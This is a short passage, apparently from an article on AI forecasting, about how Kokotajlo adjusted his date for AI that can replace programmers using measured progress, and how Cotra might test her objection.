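Kokotajlo doesn't base his forecast on the procedure alone either. By August the measured pace was about 75% of the scenario's, which implied mid-2027 for AI that can replace a company's programmers, while 60% would have implied early 2028. Lifland and colleagues report that he kept the date from his main model and moved it one month earlier to account for the scenario's pace. Cotra could accept a revision of that size and keep her objection. She could also test her first reason for it by adding hard-to-specify tasks to her next list and seeing whether those arrive early too.
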